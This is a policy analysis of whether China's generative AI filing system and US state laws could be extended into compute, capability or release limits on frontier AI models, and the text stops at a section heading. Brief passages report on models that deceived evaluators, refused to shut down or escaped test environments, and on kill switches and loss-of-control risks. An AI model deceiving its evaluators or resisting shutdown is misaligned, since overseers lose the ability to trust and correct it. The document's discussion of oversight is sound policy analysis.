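# Could existing Chinese and US state AI rules be turned into limits on frontier AI?

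## What a limit on frontier AI would require of a government

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude and their Chinese competitors. A handful of companies build them, and governments have so far regulated those companies mostly by requiring disclosure and checks before launch. China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to file their services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which tests the services before launch. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or submit to audits. None of these rules limits how large or capable a model may be.

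In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments would still be able to act if they one day judged the risks of further AI development, up to and including human extinction, to be unacceptable. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that favours an eventual global halt to that development. His question is also useful to people who do not share that aim, because a government that wants to slow only one kind of model needs much of the same regulatory machinery as one that wants to stop them all.

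### Where a limit can fall

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), much of the risk from frontier AI depends on a few decisions inside companies, chiefly whether to start a large training run and whether to release the resulting model. A government can intervene at either decision, or in between, once someone has measured what the model can do.

A compute limit applies at the start of development, by forbidding training runs above a stated amount of computation or requiring permission for them. In the version Barnett describes, governments also gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

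A capability limit forbids building, keeping or releasing a model that can do specified dangerous things. In one example from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a model capable of autonomous replication, meaning it can copy itself and keep itself running, would trigger a halt or new security measures, whatever it cost to train.

A release limit controls who may use a finished model but does not restrict training. It can block a public launch, confine access to vetted customers, or forbid open weights, the publication of a model's learned parameters for anyone to download and run. China's filing requirement applies at the release stage, and so did the US government's 2026 demand that the AI company Anthropic suspend access to one of its models.

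A limit that applies before training relies on a crude measure. A company can estimate in advance how much computation it will use, but that number is only loosely related to danger. Koessler and colleagues argue that capabilities are a better guide, but an evaluator can't test them until a model exists, and by then a limit is harder to enforce. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, so a thief or an employee could copy them easily, and no government could prove to another that every copy was gone. A limit on release also leaves the developer free to use the model in-house, which is a serious gap if the model's dangerous skill is speeding up AI research.

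### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). People easily confuse it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

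For language models there is a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N the number of active parameters (the learned numbers the model uses for each piece of text), and D the number of training tokens (word fragments the model reads). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain where the six comes from in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Running a token forward through the model to get a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. N counts only active parameters because some models use only part of their network for any given token.

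For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A fuller calculation that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. By the formula, a model of that size would need roughly 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the developer actually achieves. It is easier for an outsider to use, because the first method needs details of the model and its data that developers treat as trade secrets. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second at a common precision, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Erben and colleagues think a regulator could roughly check such estimates using public information and help from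 the companies that rent out computing.

A government has some choice about what to count in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, also counts later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. It leaves out failed experiments that informed the staff but did not contribute to the model, and it allows a 30% error in a company's estimate.

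The figure of 10^26 operations comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order was concerned with what models could do, such as help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. It told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for deciding which models companies had to report, and used 10^26 operations as a stand-in until those conditions existed. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10^23.

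*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order arbitrary. The threshold was 10^26 operations used in training, and the paper puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2.2 × 10^25, less than a quarter of that. The EU chose 10^25 for its own AI Act. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty, but California's SB 53, signed that September, uses the same 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model.

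Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models that need closer examination. They value training compute because a company can estimate it in advance, outsiders can verify it, and small firms never come near the thresholds. They would generally let evaluations determine which safeguards a model needs. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A rule that forbids training above a fixed amount of compute would therefore rely on that measure more heavily than they recommend.

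### Filing and permit

Biden's order required companies to tell the government about "ongoing or planned" training of the models it covered, but they did not have to wait for an answer. In law, this is a filing requirement, so a company may go ahead once it has submitted the information, even if the regulator never responds. A company that needs a permit must first get the regulator's consent, so inaction by the regulator blocks it.

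The current federal arrangement is weaker than a filing requirement because it is voluntary. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give agencies up to 30 days of access to a new model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service says in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order stops short of formal licensing.

The EU's system is somewhere in between. A company must notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. It does not need the Commission's approval, but the Commission can act against the model afterwards. A filing system can therefore support a limit if the government also has a separate power to refuse a model.

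### Six requirements

Barnett and colleagues catalogue 35 technical measures for halting or restricting AI, from tracking chip shipments to protecting whistleblowers. They spend little time on the legal and administrative side, which is where existing AI rules might help. For a government dealing with companies on its own territory, a limit of any of the kinds above needs six things:

1. Legal authority to say no. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to have a general-purpose model recalled from the EU market.
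2. A defined trigger. A company can work out in advance whether a run will exceed 10^26 operations, whereas Executive Order 14409 left agencies to decide later what a "covered frontier model" was.
3. Sight of the activity before it happens. Biden's order covered planned training runs and the location of large computing clusters, so officials could in principle have learned of a run before it began.
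4. A test. Executive Order 14409 directs the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities.
5. A staffed body that decides. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would fund some of the tasks in Executive Order 14409, or which organisations should do the technical work.
6. A sanction that deters. The EU's maximum fine for these providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion would risk €600 million.

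The difficulty of each requirement depends on the kind of limit. Under a compute limit, checking whether a training run exceeds the threshold is mostly arithmetic. Finding out about the run in advance is harder, because the regulator has to know about computing clusters that their owners may not disclose. A release limit is easier to monitor, since a public launch is hard to hide, and the main difficulty is testing whether the model falls under the limit.

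The government would also have to keep updating the compute threshold that triggers the limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability level that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take 10^25 in somewhere between seven months and two years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the Commission can under the AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament.

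### Latent capacity and restraint between rivals

Most governments have some of the six, but not all. Latent capacity means the legal powers, procedures, staff and data that a government already has and could redirect to a new purpose faster than it could build new ones. For example, inspectors who visit data centres to check electricity use are latent capacity for a compute limit if the law lets them check computing use too.

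Latent capacity is similar to the "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which means the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure to halt AI development on demand. Governments would build an off switch deliberately for that purpose, whereas latent capacity is whatever they happen to have for other reasons. The gaps in what they have may be basic. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, suggests research into whether officials would need to know where the major AI data centres are, and be able to shut one down quickly, to respond to an emergency.

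Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to some of the measures useful for a limit, such as mandatory reporting of capabilities, outside evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers. They consider chips that verify their own location or restrict their own use far from ready. Existing AI rules deal with the first group of measures, where the obstacles are law, money and staff.

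How quickly a government can impose a limit matters most between rivals. Suppose the US government halts training above some threshold and asks China to do the same. If the Chinese government can order its companies to stop within weeks, American developers lose a few weeks of their lead. If it first needs a new statute, the US government must either hold its own companies back until that statute takes effect or lift the halt. The same applies if China halts first. Legislation can be slow. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two years later.

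The American lead at stake is shorter than that. In May 2026, the China-policy site Geopolitechs reported estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven or eight months. Its article, *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, named after an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, predicted that any American review before release would narrow the gap, which would give Washington a reason to press Beijing for matching controls.

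A government that can impose a restriction in weeks may also be able to lift it in weeks, so a quick response does not ensure a lasting agreement. Geopolitechs describes Chinese observers who doubt that any American commitment would survive a change in Congress or the White House. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Each side would also want proof that the other was complying, and Barnett argues that sustained restraint of almost any kind requires international verification. Domestic latent capacity lets a government respond to an offer of restraint while the offer still stands, but it does not provide that proof.

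People disagree about whether the Chinese and American rules contain much of this capacity. Those who think they do can point to how regulators reuse their tools. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes how an algorithm registry created for recommendation systems became a cornerstone of Chinese AI governance, and *What is California's AI safety law?* (Brookings) presents disclosure under SB 53 as information infrastructure for future policy. On this view, a government that already knows the developers, receives their reports and employs people to read them is well ahead of one starting from nothing.

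Those who doubt that existing rules could be turned into limits on frontier AI argue that the rules were written for other purposes. Sheehan shows that the Chinese rules grew out of the Communist Party's concern with online content, and California's SB 53 avoids direct constraints on model development. On this view, a limit would mostly require a government to be able to refuse permission, know about training in advance, and test for dangerous capabilities, and it would have to build these abilities from scratch.

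## The case that China's filing system could be extended

Some analysts think Beijing could restrict a dangerous AI model through the filing system it already runs. Their main evidence is how fast that system has changed. Under the CAC's first algorithm rules, in effect from March 2022, companies could register after launch. By the second half of 2023, the agency was testing chatbots before the public could use them, although the wording of the filing requirement had barely changed. These analysts argue that if officials could tighten the procedure that much without a new statute, they could also start checking whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

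### From a form after launch to a test before it

China used registries long before it regulated algorithms. Sheehan's examples include construction projects, published books and the colour of each car. The Chinese term is *bei'an* (备案), translated as "filing" or "registration". A *bei'an* system usually collects a name, an organisation and a few other details. It gives the government a record, but officially it is not a licence. Internet regulators used it for noncommercial websites, and the CAC created a registry for blockchains in 2019.

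The algorithm registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which news, videos or products a user sees. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes the key provision, Article 24. It covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly anything that could sway opinion or bring people together to act. Within ten working days of launching such a service, the provider had to submit its name, the service's form and field, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it meant to publish. Bit Wise thinks the drafters intended a simple registration, because the deadline fell after launch. Article 27 separately required the same providers to carry out security assessments "in accordance with relevant state provisions".

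The second set of rules took effect in January 2023 and covered "deep synthesis", an official term that largely overlaps with generative AI. These rules repeated both duties but distinguished companies that offer a service from companies that supply the technology behind it. A company can do both. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for the products it sells to businesses.

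The Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires public-facing services to undergo a security assessment and to file "in accordance with" the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. It contains no filing procedure of its own, so a reader of the text alone would have expected the old form and deadline to apply.

In practice the CAC added a second procedure alongside the first, and the lawyers Bit Wise consulted call the result a dual registration system. The original algorithm registration continues and is largely a formality. The newer generative AI filing is much harder, because officials test the model themselves, often several times. The CAC does not use the lawyers' name for this second procedure, and the main public sign of it is that the agency announces these filings separately from the ordinary registry. "Practice started first," one lawyer told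 Bit Wise, "and then formal law-making may follow later."

While the CAC was working this out in the summer of 2023, it also used a security assessment procedure from 2018 for new technologies and applications, which involved the police as well. It did so only until the generative AI filing replaced that procedure. This is a small example of latent capacity, since officials who had no procedure for chatbots could use an existing one while they designed a better one.

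### One chatbot's way through the filing

A company registered in Shanghai that has built a chatbot for the general public normally starts with the ordinary algorithm registration. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) reconstructs the registration form from screenshots in the registry's user manual. The company lists every open-source and self-built dataset it used for training and the source of each. It also states whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and uploads a security self-assessment as a PDF. It does not appear to hand over the algorithm or its code.

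Most of this stays confidential. The public entry is usually a single page, and the ones Sheehan and Du read contained almost no detail. For example, the social media platform Weibo gave a formula for its "hot search" ranking that an outsider could have guessed: the sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate.

For a public chatbot, the generative AI filing follows. Bit Wise found conflicting accounts of whether the company applies for it or waits for the CAC to ask. The company's application includes these documents:

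- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement for the model
- the rules its staff follow when they label training data
- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- a set of test questions for evaluating the model's answers

The first published pass marks for this material appeared in a draft standard of October 2023, which Sheehan summarises. The draft required that less than 4% of each training dataset be objectionable content, and that more than 90% of a model's answers to prompts on sensitive subjects, such as ideology, politics, race and gender, be acceptable. It also capped the share of sensitive questions a model could refuse to answer, presumably because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise pass.

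The company then creates test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC, so that officials can question the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the agency has contracted this work out to third parties, but nobody could identify them. The CAC does not publish what the testers look for, but the insiders all agreed that politically acceptable content comes first. If the testers are unhappy with the answers, the company retrains the model and the testers question it again, repeating the process until they are satisfied.

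The Shanghai office forwards the application to the national CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a digest of a press report. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about how much testing the provincial offices do themselves and how much they leave to the national CAC, and practice may differ from province to province. Once the national CAC accepts the filing, it adds the chatbot to its public list. The CAC stays in contact with the company after launch, much as it does with ordinary online platforms.

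Filing has become faster, at least in Beijing. In February 2026, city officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving applicants one-to-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). By then the city had completed filings for 216 large models, more than anywhere else in China.

A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model follows an easier process, registering with the local CAC office instead of going through the national filing.

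By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had completed the local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November on filings in September and October. The national total was 190 in August 2024 and, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 at the end of 2025. The CAC accepted about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

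These totals show that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles a steady flow of cases. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that the CAC counts services, so the totals do not show how many models or companies China has. The agency also requires applications already online to display which filed or registered service they use, with the model's name and number. In principle, this lets officials trace a worrying model to the products built on it, which would help if they wanted to withdraw it.

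### Registration or licence

Two scholars disagree about whether this procedure works like licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, cites lawyers who say many AI firms now need only register their security assessments with local CAC offices, rather than obtain a licence before launch. Sheehan thinks regulators began treating registration "more like a licensing regime" by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

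The case for extension depends heavily on the answer. If Zhang is right, the CAC has a large collection of documents and some experience reading them, while Sheehan's account would mean it can already keep a model away from the Chinese public.

Bit Wise draws on official documents, Chinese legal commentary, and interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with several lawyers who had guided companies through the process. Its findings mostly support Sheehan. Regulators get access to the model before launch and can block it if its content controls or other safety features are inadequate.

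However, one lawyer said a company can't really fail the filing process, because it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time. The CAC publishes only the filings it accepts, so outsiders can't count the models it has held back. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had registered successfully. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have wanted to launch a public service. If none of those sixty had filed, the share among the rest would be about 56%. Even then, it's unclear how many of the remaining developers were stuck in the process and how many had never applied.

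Zhang and Sheehan may partly be describing different routes. Zhang's account fits ordinary algorithm registration and the local registration of applications built on filed models better than it fits the national filing. The lawyers' experience suggests that a company needs the CAC's consent for a new public chatbot. But Article 17 doesn't mention consent. The legal duty is still a filing, which works as a permit only because of how officials apply it.

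A permit of that kind can become stricter or looser quickly. The lawyers told Bit Wise that the procedure kept changing, so a company's experience might be out of date within three months. One said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a system in which only high-risk models went through the full process. The agency had eased its security assessments for data exports in spring 2024, partly because it could not keep up with those applications either. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised lower compliance costs for companies and better classification of models by risk. A system that sorts models by risk would suit a capability limit well, even if the CAC's immediate aim was to manage its workload.

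### How one rule helps the next

Sheehan argues more broadly that Chinese regulators build tools they can reuse. The rules on recommendation algorithms, which never mention artificial intelligence, created a registry, a standard self-assessment and a legal category of influential services. Later rules on AI could simply refer to these tools.

His chronology gives some idea of how much time this might save. The Communist Party's Central Committee made recommendation algorithms and deepfakes a priority in December 2020. Regulators signed the recommendation rules about a year later and the deep synthesis rules almost two years later. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, five days after regulators signed the deep synthesis rules, and the CAC and other agencies had a final regulation on generative AI by July 2023, less than eight months later. Part of the speed surely came from the alarm and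 excitement over ChatGPT. But the drafters also did not have to invent a filing procedure or decide which services it should cover, and the companies already knew how to file.

Officials also learned from the registry what they did not know. Early on, the CAC seems to have understood little of what companies gave it. In one meeting reported by the *Wall Street Journal*, staff from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors and simple language to explain their algorithms. Sheehan and Du still thought the registry worthwhile, because even a rough picture of the country's influential algorithms would help the CAC see where it lacked information and provide "scaffolding" for further demands. They compare it with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media. Those attempts looked clumsy, and many observers called them futile, but the government learned how the industry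 worked and gradually tightened its controls until they served its purposes.

This is a persuasive account of how the CAC came to test chatbots, but it is weaker as a forecast about frontier models, because in each case the agency was extending its reach over online services for the public, which it already regulated.

### New standards without new law

In the summer of 2026, Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher on the Chinese AI market, made the forecast directly in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, an article for the trade publication *Compliance Week*. The title refers to Anthropic's Mythos 5, to which the US government had restricted access that June because of its cyber capabilities. No Chinese laboratory had yet released a model in that class, but he thought the gap was closing quickly. He cited Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese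 company Moonshot that scored near the top on coding and on tasks where a model acts independently.

When a Chinese company does build such a model, Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to add to the filing system without changing its basic design. Moving from testing content to testing capabilities would take "no new legal theory, only new standards". These would define which models need the extra review and what evidence their developers must submit.

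The wording of the rules partly supports the argument that the filing system could be extended. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" but does not say what the assessment must examine. Officials could therefore add a test of hacking ability by changing those provisions. The draft standard of October 2023 similarly set a pass mark for content tests without an amendment to the Interim Measures.

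He suggests three additions. Developers would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities when they file. They would face stricter checks when they retrain a model or connect it to new tools. The CAC could also make a filing subject to conditions on who may use the model.

Most of the steps would stay the same for the Shanghai chatbot. The test questions would include tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in software, and the assessors would use their test accounts to see how well the model performed. If it performed too well, the CAC could withhold acceptance, or accept the filing on condition that the company served only approved customers, checked their identities and kept logs. The company would need another assessment if it later upgraded the model.

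That last step would need more work than the others. Article 17 already requires companies to update their filings, but the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one filed service in September and October 2026. AI companies revise their models far more often than that, so either most revisions don't count as changes to a filing, or companies aren't reporting them.

Hogue-Spears also describes how a powerful model might be released in stages. Government agencies and trusted institutions would test it first. Paying customers would then get access through a monitored connection to the company's servers, and a weaker version for consumers might follow. He expects the hardest decision for Beijing to be whether to allow open weights. Chinese companies have won many users abroad, particularly in poorer countries, by giving their models away, but the government could not recall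 the weights once they were released. Besides the filing, the government could limit what goes abroad through export controls, which the commerce ministry proposed for 23 AI technologies in October 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*.

He predicts a release limit triggered by a capability test. He sees "little evidence of a halt" in Chinese policy and expects development to speed up behind the controls. He acknowledges that research and internal tools fall outside the Interim Measures. So his argument, if right, shows that Beijing has a way to decide who can use a finished model, but not that it could stop a training run.

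### What the 2026 rules reused

Two policies from spring 2026 help show whether the CAC still builds on its existing system. One covers AI companions and the other covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

The companion rules are binding. The CAC and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026 as interim measures for services that simulate human interaction, and they took effect in July. They make providers responsible for security throughout the life of a service, including its deployment, upgrades and closure, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). They also bar providers from passing users' interaction data to third parties.

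The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) lists a companion service among the 133 services that completed the generative AI filing in September and October under the Interim Measures of 2023. Three others in that batch run on mobile phones. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) identifies them as products of the phone makers Honor and Xiaomi and the AI company StepFun. Seven other phone services had filed in July. The CAC has thus brought two new kinds of product into its existing filing system, which is the pattern Sheehan described.

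The policy on agents has less legal force. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, China's state planning commission and its industry ministry published "implementation opinions" on the use and development of agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the document as important because it treats agents as a separate subject of regulation, no longer just another application of language models. But it is a policy framework, and when Chinese regulators want to impose binding duties, they issue rules like the companion measures. An agent offered to the public as a generative AI service may still have to file, because Article 17 would apply to it.

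In the review *China's new AI rules*, Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, groups both documents with new rules on AI ethics and sees a shift from broad principles to detailed requirements based on risk. This reading helps the case for extension, but the risks that rules on AI companions address, such as the misuse of intimate conversations, are very different from those of a model that can break into computer networks.

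The CAC also polices products after launch. In July 2026 it announced that the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The agency clearly has the staff to act against large numbers of AI services, though most of those cases probably needed far less technical skill than evaluating a frontier model would.

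### The Cybersecurity Law and the safety framework

The companion measures and the 2023 Interim Measures are departmental rules. A statute would give officials firmer ground for refusing a model, and China now has one that mentions AI. On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) lists among the changes a provision to promote the safety and development of AI. Hogue-Spears sees this as further evidence that Beijing prefers to extend existing instruments, since it added a clause to an existing law instead of writing a separate AI act.

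The clause looks like a modest basis for limits on frontier models. A provision to promote safe development gives the CAC political backing for more detailed standards, which may be enough for Hogue-Spears's argument. But it does not expressly empower the CAC to forbid a model above a stated level of capability.

The AI Safety Governance Framework gives a clearer indication of what a future capability test would contain. A national standards committee produces the framework under the CAC's guidance and has updated it every September since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the committee China's most influential AI standards body and treats the framework as a guide to how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. The framework is a technical document that companies have no legal duty to follow.

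The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework mentioned that AI might help people acquire knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and that a system might one day escape human control. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, gave more detail on how to address such dangers. It contains more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. These include ways to return to an earlier version of a model during development, and the technical remedies include kill switches. Version 2.0 also began to explore how to grade risks by severity.

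The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to a report from the state news agency, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). This version puts more weight on matching safety measures to the level of risk. Li Yangchun, an official at a research institute that helped write it, described a system of checks in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review or spot-check them. His remarks appear in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report that the national radio broadcaster republished. Chatbot companies already go through a similar process in the generative AI filing, which involves a self-assessment report, outside testers and a final decision by the CAC.

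Version 3.0 of the framework has five grades of risk, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews. It discusses cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. An appendix recommends that every agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a human approve its high-risk actions. The CAC could use the grades to trigger stricter review by making the filing harder for services in the top one or two. This might happen through a route OhmyNews describes, in which the framework shapes national standards, the standards shape rules for each industry, and companies then apply those rules.

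Coverage of version 3.0 suggests that the transition would not be easy. In the report that 央广网 republished, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still urgently needed regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. A government that has yet to establish those tests is some way from being able to test reliably for dangerous capabilities. The framework also covers far more than frontier risk. OhmyNews found that it lists ideological security, cultural diversity and foreign export controls alongside loss of control, so a five-grade scale could give its highest grade to politically harmful content.

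Senior officials appear to want to do more about AI capabilities. In an article for the magazine *China Cyberspace*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in cyberattacks, in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale. He called for a platform to supervise AI safety and for better early warning of risks, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. Political security still came first among the six risks he listed, with cyberattacks second.

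A dedicated AI law could give the CAC or another agency the explicit power that Article 17 does not. In July 2026, the state planning commission said it would speed up work on such a law, according to Merits & Tree.

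## The case that China's filing system would not transfer

The CAC may have real power over chatbots and still be badly placed to limit frontier AI. Its testers look mostly for forbidden content. They see a model only after training, and only if its developer wants to offer it to the Chinese public. The agency also has many filings to process, and Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, which no regulator can take back. Each of these objections has a reply, but several of the replies support only a limit on release.

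### What the testers look for

The rules have the same emphasis on political content that lawyers described to Bit Wise. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) begins its list of duties with upholding the "Core Socialist Values", then bars subversive, separatist, obscene and false content, according to the English copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI law.

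To check a chatbot for politically unacceptable content, a tester asks it sensitive questions and reads the answers. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network is different work. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives models narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. It also places them in simulated networks with built-in flaws to see whether they can carry out a long attack without help. Experience in recognising politically unacceptable answers is almost no help in running such tests, or in judging whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

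Geopolitechs, whose author takes part in unofficial US-Chinese talks on AI, reported in May 2026 that Chinese policymakers still talked mainly about practical matters such as model filing, content compliance and copyright, while the Americans talked about catastrophic risks. Two months later, Chinese authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of the concerns behind the benchmark, and neither has much to do with attacking other people's computers.

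However, Chinese officials have also begun to talk about dangerous capabilities. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. The May policy on agents lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, and China has started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Companies already have to disclose some technical assessments when they file. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity among them, although "cybersecurity" here probably means how well the company protects its own system, not how well the model could attack someone else's.

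The CAC might not need to run the new tests itself, since some lawyers believe it already pays outside bodies to test chatbots. So the objection about purpose mostly shows that the agency lacks the right testers and test questions. Its procedure of repeated testing before launch would work just as well for a hacking test.

### Research and internal use

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A company can therefore train a model of any size without filing it, and use that model to write software or help design the next one. It can also release the model only outside mainland China without filing it. Bit Wise thought some companies might launch overseas first while they waited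 for approval at home.

The drafters narrowed the scope deliberately. Their April 2023 draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public, according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final text dropped "develops", stopped covering companies that serve the public only indirectly, and added the exemption. The law firm Han Kun (2023) thought the final version emphasized encouraging innovation more than the draft did.

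Officials do have some room for interpretation. The Measures do not define "the public", and Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) warned that a broad reading could make it unclear what is exempt. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that regulators do read the term broadly and sometimes include products meant only for businesses. Article 22 helps regulators do this because it counts a company as a provider even if customers reach its model only through a programming interface.

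But no plausible reading of "the public" covers a model that only its developer uses. A release limit can work despite that gap, but a compute limit can't, because it has to cover every large training run, whether or not a product follows. A ban on building or keeping a dangerous model can't work with that gap either.

### A model that already exists

The CAC's testing starts when a company hands over test accounts, after the model has been trained. If the testers found that the model could attack a power grid, the CAC could keep it off the Chinese market, but the company would still have the weights. The filing also gives officials no warning before a large training run begins.

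Companies usually retrain a chatbot that fails the content tests, but retraining is a less reliable remedy here. A model trained to refuse requests for attack code may still be able to write it, and a user who gets around the refusal can use that ability.

Two articles of the Interim Measures do apply to earlier stages. Article 7 requires providers to follow the law in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Article 19 requires them to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give technical help. Officials could use Article 19 to ask how a model became good at hacking. However, both articles apply to "providers", which the Measures define as organisations and individuals that offer a service. Neither article covers how much computation a company may use.

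A better reply is that companies plan for the test. If a developer expects the CAC to reject a model with strong hacking skills, and it needs Chinese customers to pay for the training, it has a good reason not to build one. Developers can try to limit these skills during training. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This pressure would not work on a developer that wanted the dangerous model for its own use.

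China is also adding checks before launch. Rules in force since March 2026 require organisations to set up internal ethics committees to review their AI work, and high-risk projects may also need review by outside experts. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* includes highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings among its examples of such projects. In early November an official at the state planning commission said China intended to build security measures into the development process, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Such reviews could come much closer to the decision to train, but a company's own committee is unlikely to stop its most expensive project.

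### More filings than the CAC can examine closely

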